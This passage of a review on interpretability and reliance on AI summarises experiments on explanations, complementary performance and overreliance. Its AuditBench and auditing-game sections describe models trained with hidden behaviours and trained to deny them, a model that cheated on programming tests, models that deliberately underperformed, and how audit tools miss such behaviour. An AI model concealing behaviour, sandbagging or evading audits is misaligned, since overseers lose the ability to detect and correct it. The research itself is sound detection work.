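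This is a good argument for trying a simple model first, especially with structured data, but it is harder to apply to images and text. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but nobody has a comparably simple substitute for a large language model. People also have to notice the faults that a simple model makes visible, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants often missed them when they could see the weights. The tie between COMPAS and the three rules shows only that the extra facts COMPAS uses don't improve accuracy. Both could still be too inaccurate for bail decisions.

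### The accuracy of a person working with the model

When a person makes the final decision, researchers can measure how often she is right with the model's help. The most demanding standard is complementary performance, which means that the person and the model together do better than either does alone:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{together}} > \max(\text{Acc}_{\text{person}},\ \text{Acc}_{\text{model}}).$$

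Suppose a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time, a model alone is right 85%, and the doctor using the model is right 80%. Researchers can report that the model improved her accuracy by 5 points, even though patients would have received more correct diagnoses from the model alone.

The table shows one way the doctor's and the model's separate answers to 1,000 yes-or-no cases could produce these figures.

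| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 640 | 110 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 210 | 40 |

The doctor and the model disagree about 320 cases. If she tossed a coin each time, she would on average be right in 160 of these and in 800 cases overall, which is the 80% in the example. The 5-point gain therefore requires no ability to tell when the model is wrong. To beat the model, she would have to choose the right answer in more than 210 of the 320 disagreements. If she always chose correctly, she would reach 96%.

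In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combine 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. They call an improvement over people alone "augmentation" and an improvement over the better of people alone and AI alone "synergy". They express each as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the pooled standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

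| People and AI together, compared with | $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. One of the studies shows both patterns, using the same design and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks.

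| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The people who assessed hotel reviews scored higher than the 64% they would have got by tossing a coin to choose between their own answers and the AI's, but they still overruled the AI too often when it was right.

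Augmentation is the more relevant measure when law or ethics requires a person to make the decision. But it only weakly supports a claim that an explanation made a system more trustworthy, because most of the gain may come from the model's answers. To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same answers without explanations. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither augmentation nor synergy differed significantly between experiments with explanations and those without. But the experiments varied widely in other ways, so this comparison could easily have missed an effect of explanations in particular settings.

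The same researchers later studied generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. Augmentation was again positive ($g$ = 0.53) and synergy negative ($g$ = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, so for the other 91%, a reader can't tell whether the person's involvement helped or hurt.

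This time, explanations were associated with greater augmentation. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because they tested many such factors and experiments with explanations may differ in other ways. The result could also arise if explanations simply led people to accept more answers from an AI system that was better at the task than they were.

People can accept more of an AI's predictions without making better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained them, but their average accuracy did not meaningfully improve. People who saw only the predictions were already more likely to follow correct ones than incorrect ones.

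Explanations are more likely to help when they contain something the person doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments on this basis. Explanations improved accuracy when people tried to spot deceptive texts, but barely improved it when they judged whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations added little information to what people's own judgements already contained. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information their judgements lack.

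There is reason to expect better results from future human–AI combinations. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall loss or gain among studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) points out that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. There is tentative evidence that synergy was somewhat higher in experiments that told participants the correct answers.

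### Finding spurious cues

Explanations could also support trust by helping people find faults before a model does harm. In Ribeiro and colleagues' study, students noticed that a classifier was using snow to identify wolves, but snow is easy to see in a photograph. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would also reveal a cue that nobody suspected.

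They trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a misleading cue to one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a model $f$ had learned the cue for class $c$, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes and measured

$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\bigl[f(x\text{ with cue})=c \mid f(x)\ne c\bigr].$$

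A model counted as spurious if the score was above 0.85 and as normal if every such score was below 0.1. The marker classifier would score 1, because adding a marker always changes "healthy" to "pneumonia".

When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, heat maps usually highlighted it. On a similarity scale where random images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1, the maps scored between 0.47 and 0.88 against an ideal map showing only the tag. But maps for normal models, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.41 and 0.81, so an engineer who saw a highlighted tag could not conclude that the model was using it. If she looked only at images without a tag, no heat map could highlight one. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

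In another experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw no explanations, while others saw heat maps, scores for how much the model relied on chosen concepts, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The researchers warned half the participants about possible spurious cues.

| Median rating | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, with warning |
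|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the explanations lowered people's ratings of the spurious model, but the median was still the middle of the scale. Training images lowered the rating of the normal model just as much, so in that case the lower rating didn't show that people had detected the fault. Only concept scores with a warning led people to reject the spurious model. Someone has to choose which concepts to test, so this method is better suited to checking for a suspected fault than to discovering an unknown one.

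*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of models that rely on spurious cues with explanations of normal models. A difference between the two sets of explanations shows that they contain relevant information. But an engineer usually has only one model, and has to recognise that something is wrong without a normal model to compare it with.

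### AuditBench

Auditing games are a more elaborate version of this test for language models. An investigator tries to find a hidden behaviour that researchers have trained into a model. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues created 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

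They planted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that revealed nothing or by both doing this and penalising confessions.

The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. After a fixed amount of investigation, it wrote ten guesses. Another language model counted the audit as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

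This scoring is lenient, because nine wrong guesses don't lower the score. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the success rate doesn't show how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model.

Some of the tools were black-box, meaning they used only the model's inputs and outputs. Others were white-box and read or altered the model's activations.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Type | Success rate |
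|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Completing ordinary text, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer from a given opening, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that produced many varied inputs. Without the helper, the same three black-box tools did no better than chat alone. Steering towards honesty did harm because the model often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

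The value of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table gives the average effect of all five white-box tools compared with chat alone.

| How the behaviour was planted | How the model learned not to confess | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Penalties for confessing | −3.5 points |
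| Conversations | Penalties for confessing | −3.8 points |

A researcher who had tested only the first kind of model would have concluded that white-box tools help. On the hardest models, in the last row, no tool, black-box or white-box, improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

White-box tools sometimes made a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and by chat alone the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with either of two black-box tools. Another model cheated on programming tests. The autoencoder gave a good clue by showing features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might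 make better use of such clues.

### Different baselines in auditing games

Other papers report that white-box tools succeed in auditing games. This is mostly compatible with AuditBench, because they compare the tools with different alternatives.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that their tool matched or exceeded the best existing interpretability methods. This result helps someone who has already decided to examine a model's activations, but it doesn't show that doing so works better than asking the model well-chosen questions.

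In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared white-box tools with both simple baselines and black-box methods. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. White-box tools helped another language model guess the secret more often than the simple baselines did. Black-box methods worked better still, especially giving the model the opening words of a confession and letting it continue. Whether the experiment favors white-box tools therefore depends on the baseline.

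In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues tested their tool on a deliberately misaligned model from an earlier auditing game. Agents with the tool found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than baseline agents, even without access to the training data that caused it. The result is meaningful, but it covers only one model, and AuditBench shows how much such results can change with the training method.

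To support a claim that auditors need interpretability tools, researchers should measure how much the tools improve on the best black-box audit they can run. AuditBench comes close, but it added one tool at a time to ordinary chat, so it doesn't show whether an auditor who already had the best black-box tool would find more with a white-box tool. Black-box methods are not always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which investigators with only black-box access couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

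### Planted and natural faults

Planted faults are useful because researchers know what the fault is, but they may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

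Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average with one training method. The rate was 10.8% when the quirk was mixed into the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise, and 16.3% when the model learned the quirk from another model's outputs. The ranking of the training methods by identification rate changed with the quirk, the interpretability tool and the underlying model, so no single kind of planted fault can serve as a reliable test.

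The best results also generally required a copy of the model from before the quirk was added. Someone auditing a new commercial model often has no copy that differs only in the fault she is looking for. Szablewski and colleagues used models with only about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so their exact figures may not apply to dangerous behaviour in larger models.

Karvonen and colleagues, whose activation-reading tools did not improve predictions of naturally occurring behaviour, suggest a reason for the difference. Training a model narrowly on one quirk often leaves traces of it in unrelated conversations. If a model is hiding a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active even though nothing in the prompt refers to it. A natural fault often depends on an ordinary detail of the prompt. The concept for that detail would be active anyway, so finding it doesn't show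 that it caused the behaviour.

White-box tools have nevertheless helped with natural faults. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was persistently treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They confirmed the problem in the data, which matters because the tool can invent details. However, in Karvonen and colleagues' test, language models could often guess this cause without the tool, so it may not have been necessary.

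A case like this shows that an audit can find a real fault, but nobody knows how many others it missed. Planted faults provide a detection rate, though perhaps one that is too high for natural faults. The rate matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful behaviour, and that an audit would detect it with probability $d$ and never raise a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance should be

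$$\frac{0.1(1-d)}{0.1(1-d)+0.9}.$$

In AuditBench, the best tool succeeded about 87% of the time on the easiest models, while the average success rate on the hardest models was 22%. If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and an audit with no false positives finds nothing, that chance falls to 1.4% when the audit's detection rate is 87%, but only to 8% when it is 22%.

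## Reliance and overtrust

Most people who use a model never audit it. They see an output, sometimes with an explanation, and decide whether to act on the output. Acting on it is called reliance, and researchers can observe it directly instead of asking people about their trust in questionnaires.

If the researchers know the correct answers, they can put each decision into one of four groups.

| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
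|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **Person rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

These labels depend on how each case turned out, which can be unfair to the person. Suppose a clerk at hospital A can't read X-rays and accepts every output of the X-ray classifier, which is right for 900 of 1,000 patients. He overrelies 100 times, but he can't tell which outputs are wrong, and he would make more mistakes if he rejected some at random. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore distinguishes judging reliance by its outcome from judging it as a strategy, given how well the person and the AI can be expected to do. Accepting every output is the clerk's best strategy, even though it leads to 100 mistakes.

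People can accept a wrong output without overtrusting the system. The evidence of overtrust is stronger when they would have caught the error on their own, or when an explanation makes them accept more wrong outputs than they did without it.

### Measures of reliance

The simplest measures are two acceptance rates:

$$H = \frac{\text{right outputs accepted}}{\text{all right outputs}}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{all wrong outputs}}.$$

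Ideally, $H$ is 100% and $F$ is 0%. Researchers need both, because an explanation that raises overall acceptance may have raised either one.

A high $H$ can also mean that the person already agreed with the model. To separate agreement from influence, many researchers ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice, and let them answer again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of the field, describes two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues calculate using this procedure. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their answer when they were right at first and the advice was wrong.

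In the earlier example, a doctor and a model disagree about 320 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The model is right in 210 of these and the doctor in 110. After seeing the model's advice, she switches to its answer in 168 of the 210 cases where it is right, so her relative AI reliance is 80%. She keeps her own answer in 44 of the 110 cases where she is right, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. She usually accepts correct advice, but she also gives up most of her own correct answers when the model contradicts them.

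Her overreliance depends on the formula.

| Definition of overreliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, out of all wrong advice | 106 / 150 | 71% |
| Right answers given up, out of those the model contradicted | 66 / 110 | 60% |
| Right answers given up, out of all initial disagreements | 66 / 320 | 21% |

The first figure includes the 40 cases in which she and the model made the same mistake, so the advice gave her no reason to reconsider. The last figure is lower because the model was right in most disagreements. All three definitions appear in the literature. Raees and Papangelis use the third as the formula for overreliance in their appendix, although their main text also defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice.

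From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis selected 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten took what they call the traditional view, which counts final decisions that accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and the other two used a "dominance" view, which classifies the AI's influence on each decision as beneficial or harmful. Overreliance rates from different papers may therefore measure different things. Sixteen of the 22 reported accuracy, 13 reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance.

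Schemmer and colleagues' ratios are more informative about influence, but they require people to give an initial answer, which can change what they do next. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, for instance, showing people the model's weights did no clear harm when they had already made their own estimates. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used this procedure, at least in part, so they may underestimate overreliance in workplaces where the AI's answer appears immediately.

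### Sensitivity and bias

An explanation can change reliance by helping people tell right outputs from wrong ones, or by making them readier to accept anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these effects. It assumes that each output gives a person some impression of being right, which varies from case to case along a bell curve. The curve for right outputs is shifted upwards from the curve for wrong ones, and the person accepts an output when her impression exceeds a threshold. If $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

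$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(H)+z(F)\bigr].$$

*Sensitivity*, $d'$, is the distance between the two curves. It is zero when people accept right and wrong outputs equally often. *Bias*, $c$, is the position of the threshold, and a negative value means people lean towards accepting them.

For example, someone who accepts 69% of right outputs and 31% of wrong ones has a sensitivity of 1 and no bias. If an explanation raises these rates to 84% and 50%, her bias becomes −0.5 but her sensitivity is still 1, so she accepts more outputs without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones. If the explanation had raised only the rate for right outputs, her sensitivity would have risen to 1.5.

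Unlike accuracy, neither measure depends directly on how many of the outputs are wrong, which makes experiments easier to compare. But the bell curves are an assumption, the formula fails when someone accepts all or none of the outputs, and estimates from a few dozen decisions are very imprecise.

### Explanations of classifiers

In many early experiments, people became more accurate when they were given an AI's explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those experiments was usually much better than the participants, so they could improve just by agreeing with it more often, whether or not they understood the explanations.

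Bansal and colleagues selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or, for the LSAT, written arguments. Some explanations came from the AI and others from experts.

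In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people working with an AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone in every condition, but explanations did not significantly increase their accuracy. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, leaving little net change. In an earlier pilot with 50 workers in each of three conditions, highlighting evidence for both possible verdicts on a beer review caused less overreliance than highlighting evidence for the AI's verdict alone, perhaps because people who saw only one side stopped reading too soon. But it did not make people more accurate overall. The researchers then tried showing both sides only when the AI was unsure, which produced no significant improvement either.

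The workers had no special training, but experts can misuse explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists, for whom many interpretability tools were built. They observed 11 data scientists using two popular tools, SHAP and a kind of readable model called a generalised additive model, on a dataset with common faults such as badly handled missing values. They then surveyed 197 more. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Many trusted the tools too much, and some took the existence of a chart as a sign that the model was sound, or invented reasons for suspicious patterns instead of investigating them.

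A faithful chart showed the data scientists where to look for a fault, but they explained the fault away. This is overtrust in an interpretability tool, which can lead to overtrust in the model.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested a situation much like the X-ray classifier with the scanner marker. They showed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states nine written cases each of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that diagnosed heart failure in patients with a high body mass index. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to also see heat maps,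 which for the biased models highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The biased models harmed clinicians' performance much more than the standard models improved it. Heat maps recovered only about two points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped somewhat, but they clearly did not protect most clinicians. These results suggest that many clinicians would accept the classifier's diagnosis even when the heat map highlighted a scanner marker.

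### Explanations from language models

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use a language model to answer factual questions. They then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 participants that varied whether the model's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

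Written explanations also made evaluators more compliant with AI advice in a study described in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. The evaluators were screening submissions to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve. They made better decisions with a language model's recommendations alone than without AI. Adding explanations did not improve their decisions and made them less likely to challenge the advice when it was wrong.

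In a randomised trial described by the MIT Media Lab, a chatbot's deceptive reasons for believing or disbelieving information changed people's beliefs more often than accurate reasons did. The deceptive reasons could also make people believe false information more than they had without AI. A researcher who used the bias measure to look only at how far an explanation moved people towards acceptance would count such deceptive explanations as successful.

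Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much*, tested whether reasoning traces help people solve problems. In their preregistered experiment, 559 participants answered ten LSAT-style questions. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw the full trace before the answer, and a third saw a summary of the trace beside the answer. Summaries raised people's trust and made the system more pleasant to use, but did not change their performance. With an open-weight model that wrote long traces, the full traces lowered performance. Participants in all three groups overestimated how well they had done, and neither the full traces nor the summaries helped them judge this more accurately.

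### A revised conclusion about persuasion

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) substantially changed their conclusions after reanalysing their experiment. The first version of their paper, *The Persuasion Paradox*, argued that fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without reliably making them more accurate. It found that explanations substantially reduced people's ability to recover from the AI's mistakes on visual puzzles. The current version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, concludes that no form of support was consistently best.

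All three studies tested university students, who earned money for each correct answer. In the smallest, 27 students chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation, which was either written by a language model or shown as a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Their confidence rose only with the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. This is the clearest evidence for the original argument, but it comes from very few people.

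The other studies gave 100 students similar puzzles and 80 students LSAT questions, with 20 students in each condition. The AI's accuracy was always about 60%.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy, puzzles | Accuracy, LSAT | AI mistakes corrected, LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.5% | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| Expert's explanation | Not tested | 55.5% | 36.2% |
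| Probability of each option | 60.5% | 47.0% | 35.0% |

Students solving the puzzles corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they saw a written explanation, compared with 37.5% when they saw probabilities. The paper's first version treated this as strong evidence that explanations hide errors, but in the current version the differences in error recovery are not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The first version also reported the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery, in both the puzzle study and the LSAT study. At least one of the original tests was probably mistaken, because two different measures are very unlikely to give the same statistic.

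On the LSAT, the language model's explanations led people to accept more of its right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. Explanations that were merely persuasive would not be expected to improve people's ability to tell the two apart. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written arguments suit written questions, whereas using a verbal explanation on a puzzle requires readers to translate it back into shapes. Probabilities helped little on the LSAT because the model often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

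The revision also weakens the first version's claim that trust ratings predict performance poorly. In both studies, the form of support that students rated most trustworthy also had the best accuracy: probabilities for the puzzles and the language model's explanations for the LSAT. But the ratings of the other LSAT options did not match their order of accuracy, and three options are too few to establish a pattern.

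Fernandes et al. and Bansal et al. tested many more participants on similar questions and found no such benefit. The LSAT result is large enough to take seriously, but it needs replication with more than 20 people per condition.

### Reasoning traces for answers people can't check

Another experiment from 2026 tested explanations on people who mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. The problems were difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from a dataset based on the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. Each participant judged whether a language model had answered eight questions correctly, and four of its answers were wrong. Participants were paid $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

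Each of the five groups had about 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against the answer. The acceptance rates below come from the experiment, and the sensitivity and bias figures are this report's own calculations.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Bias ($c$) |
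|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The paper reports that traces and one-sided explanations make people more likely to accept answers, whether or not the answers are right. It also reports that, of the conditions tested, only two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

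This summary does not fit the figures for traces well. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. If traces had only persuaded people, sensitivity would have stayed at 0.16, and the same rise for right answers would have raised acceptance of wrong ones to about 70%. Instead, sensitivity was slightly higher with traces than with two-sided arguments, and the two conditions tied for the best accuracy, at 60.4%.

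Traces and two-sided arguments differ mainly in their effect on bias. Traces made people more willing to accept answers, whereas two-sided arguments left that willingness almost unchanged. Given 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people with traces would accept about seven more of each than people with two-sided arguments. Two-sided arguments are therefore the better choice when a wrong answer would be especially harmful. The one-sided explanations come closest to the paper's description because they increased acceptance of wrong answers, but they increased acceptance of right answers by much more.

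The experiment is too small to establish that traces inform people, or to rank traces against two-sided arguments. Each rate is based on only about 100 judgements. Traces increased sensitivity by about 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.9, so the results are compatible with traces helping a great deal or not at all. The true interval is probably wider, because each person made several judgements, which are unlikely to be independent.

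Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided arguments, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the full traces. One would expect nearly the reverse ranking, because the model wrote the traces on the way to its answers, while the one-sided explanations were written afterwards to defend them.

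The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the number of judgements behind the ratings of full traces.

| Participant's rating of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

People accepted almost every answer when they found the trace helpful, and their sensitivity was only about 0.2. When they didn't find it helpful, they rejected most of the wrong answers and about half of the right ones, and their sensitivity was about 0.8. A developer who selected traces for helpfulness might therefore remove the ones that had led people to notice mistakes. However, participants rated each trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

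### The cost of checking

Some experiments find that explanations reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether checking an answer is worth the effort. When an explanation is as hard to check as the original problem, people may reasonably ignore it and accept the answer.

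"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" reports five studies in which 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. A highlighted path is a good explanation here because following it is much easier than solving a large maze. Such explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard, but not when it was easy enough to check the answer without help. Explanations that took more effort to use reduced overreliance less. People also overrelied less when they could earn more money for correct answers.

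The idea fits in one inequality. Suppose an output has a probability $q$ of being wrong, a check would reveal the mistake with probability $r$, accepting a mistake costs $L$, and the check costs $k$ in time and effort. Checking is worthwhile if

$$q\,r\,L > k.$$

In the exam experiment, half the answers were wrong and each mistaken judgement cost participants 25 cents. If careful reading would have caught a third of the wrong answers, it was worth about 4 cents per question. The basic payment was $3 for roughly 20 minutes, or 15 cents a minute, so that gain equalled about 17 seconds of pay. Few people could follow a long derivation in that time. Participants' overreliance may be due as much to the payment as to the explanations.

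Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer, however well it describes the model's reasoning. If an explanation highlights a path through a maze, people can check the answer by following the path to the exit. A heat map over the lungs shows which areas influenced an X-ray classifier, but a doctor still has to read the X-ray to know whether the patient has pneumonia. Fok and Weld think most decisions are hard to verify whatever the explanation, which would limit how much any explanation method could improve them.

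This account explains much of the evidence. Sources helped Kim and colleagues' participants because people can look up facts. Written arguments may have helped Cohen and colleagues' students on the LSAT because the question contains everything needed to test the argument. The same kind of text was hard to compare with a grid of shapes. The account would also explain why faithful explanations often fail to improve decisions, since being faithful to the model doesn't make its answer easier to check.

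But people can also reject an answer without verifying an alternative. Kim and colleagues found that a contradiction in an explanation is a warning even to someone who can't solve the problem, and some of the unhelpful traces in the exam experiment may have worked the same way. A radiologist can't tell from a heat map over a scanner marker whether a patient is ill, but she has good reason to ignore the classifier. The theory is more convincing if it includes such warnings. An explanation helps when people can see a difference between the explanations of right and wrong answers, and when avoiding the mistake is worth the effort of noticing that difference.

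The format can matter for experts too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and others in which radiologists made the best diagnoses, and relied on a language model more appropriately, when it explained its advice step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors know that format well. These results fit the verification account, because step-by-step reasoning gives a specialist separate claims to compare with the image.

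Designers can also encourage people to check the AI's advice without changing the explanation. Raees and Papangelis list several methods that improved reliance in individual experiments, such as making people think before they see the advice or offering them a second opinion. The usual feature-based and example-based explanations had no clear effect. Across their sample, seven experiments reported that the intervention had a positive effect, five reported a negative effect and six reported no explicit effect, so even the promising methods need testing in each new setting.

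### Samples, effect sizes and error rates

Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used laypeople or online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Many gave people tasks unrelated to their expertise. Someone who earns a few cents for classifying a review has less reason to check the AI than a doctor does, so the rates of overreliance in these experiments may not apply in hospitals. But Kaur and colleagues found overreliance among data scientists, and Jabbour and colleagues found it among clinicians, though the clinicians were reading written cases. It also appeared among the MIT Solve evaluators, who were judging real submissions.

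Most experiments last a single session, so they can't show whether people who use a model for a year learn where it fails or stop checking it.

Many of the effects are too small to detect reliably with the samples used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 55%, researchers need about 1,560 independent judgements of wrong answers in each group. If each person judges four, each group needs roughly 390 people, and the exam experiment had about 25. A result of "no significant difference" from a small study is therefore weak evidence either that an explanation is harmless or that it doesn't help.

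The error rate is the least realistic part of many experimental designs. Researchers often make 40% or 50% of the answers wrong to observe enough mistakes, but people rarely keep using a system that is wrong that often. If the model in the exam experiment had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would have accepted fewer wrong answers.

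| Strategy | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Judging the answer alone | 59% |
| Using full traces | 72% |
| Using arguments on both sides | 66% |
| Accepting every answer | 90% |

Traces and two-sided arguments no longer perform equally well, and accepting every answer does better than either. In practice, people would probably accept more answers from a better model, so the exact figures would change. But with a sensitivity of only about 0.5, hardly anyone could do better than accepting everything if both kinds of mistake were equally bad.

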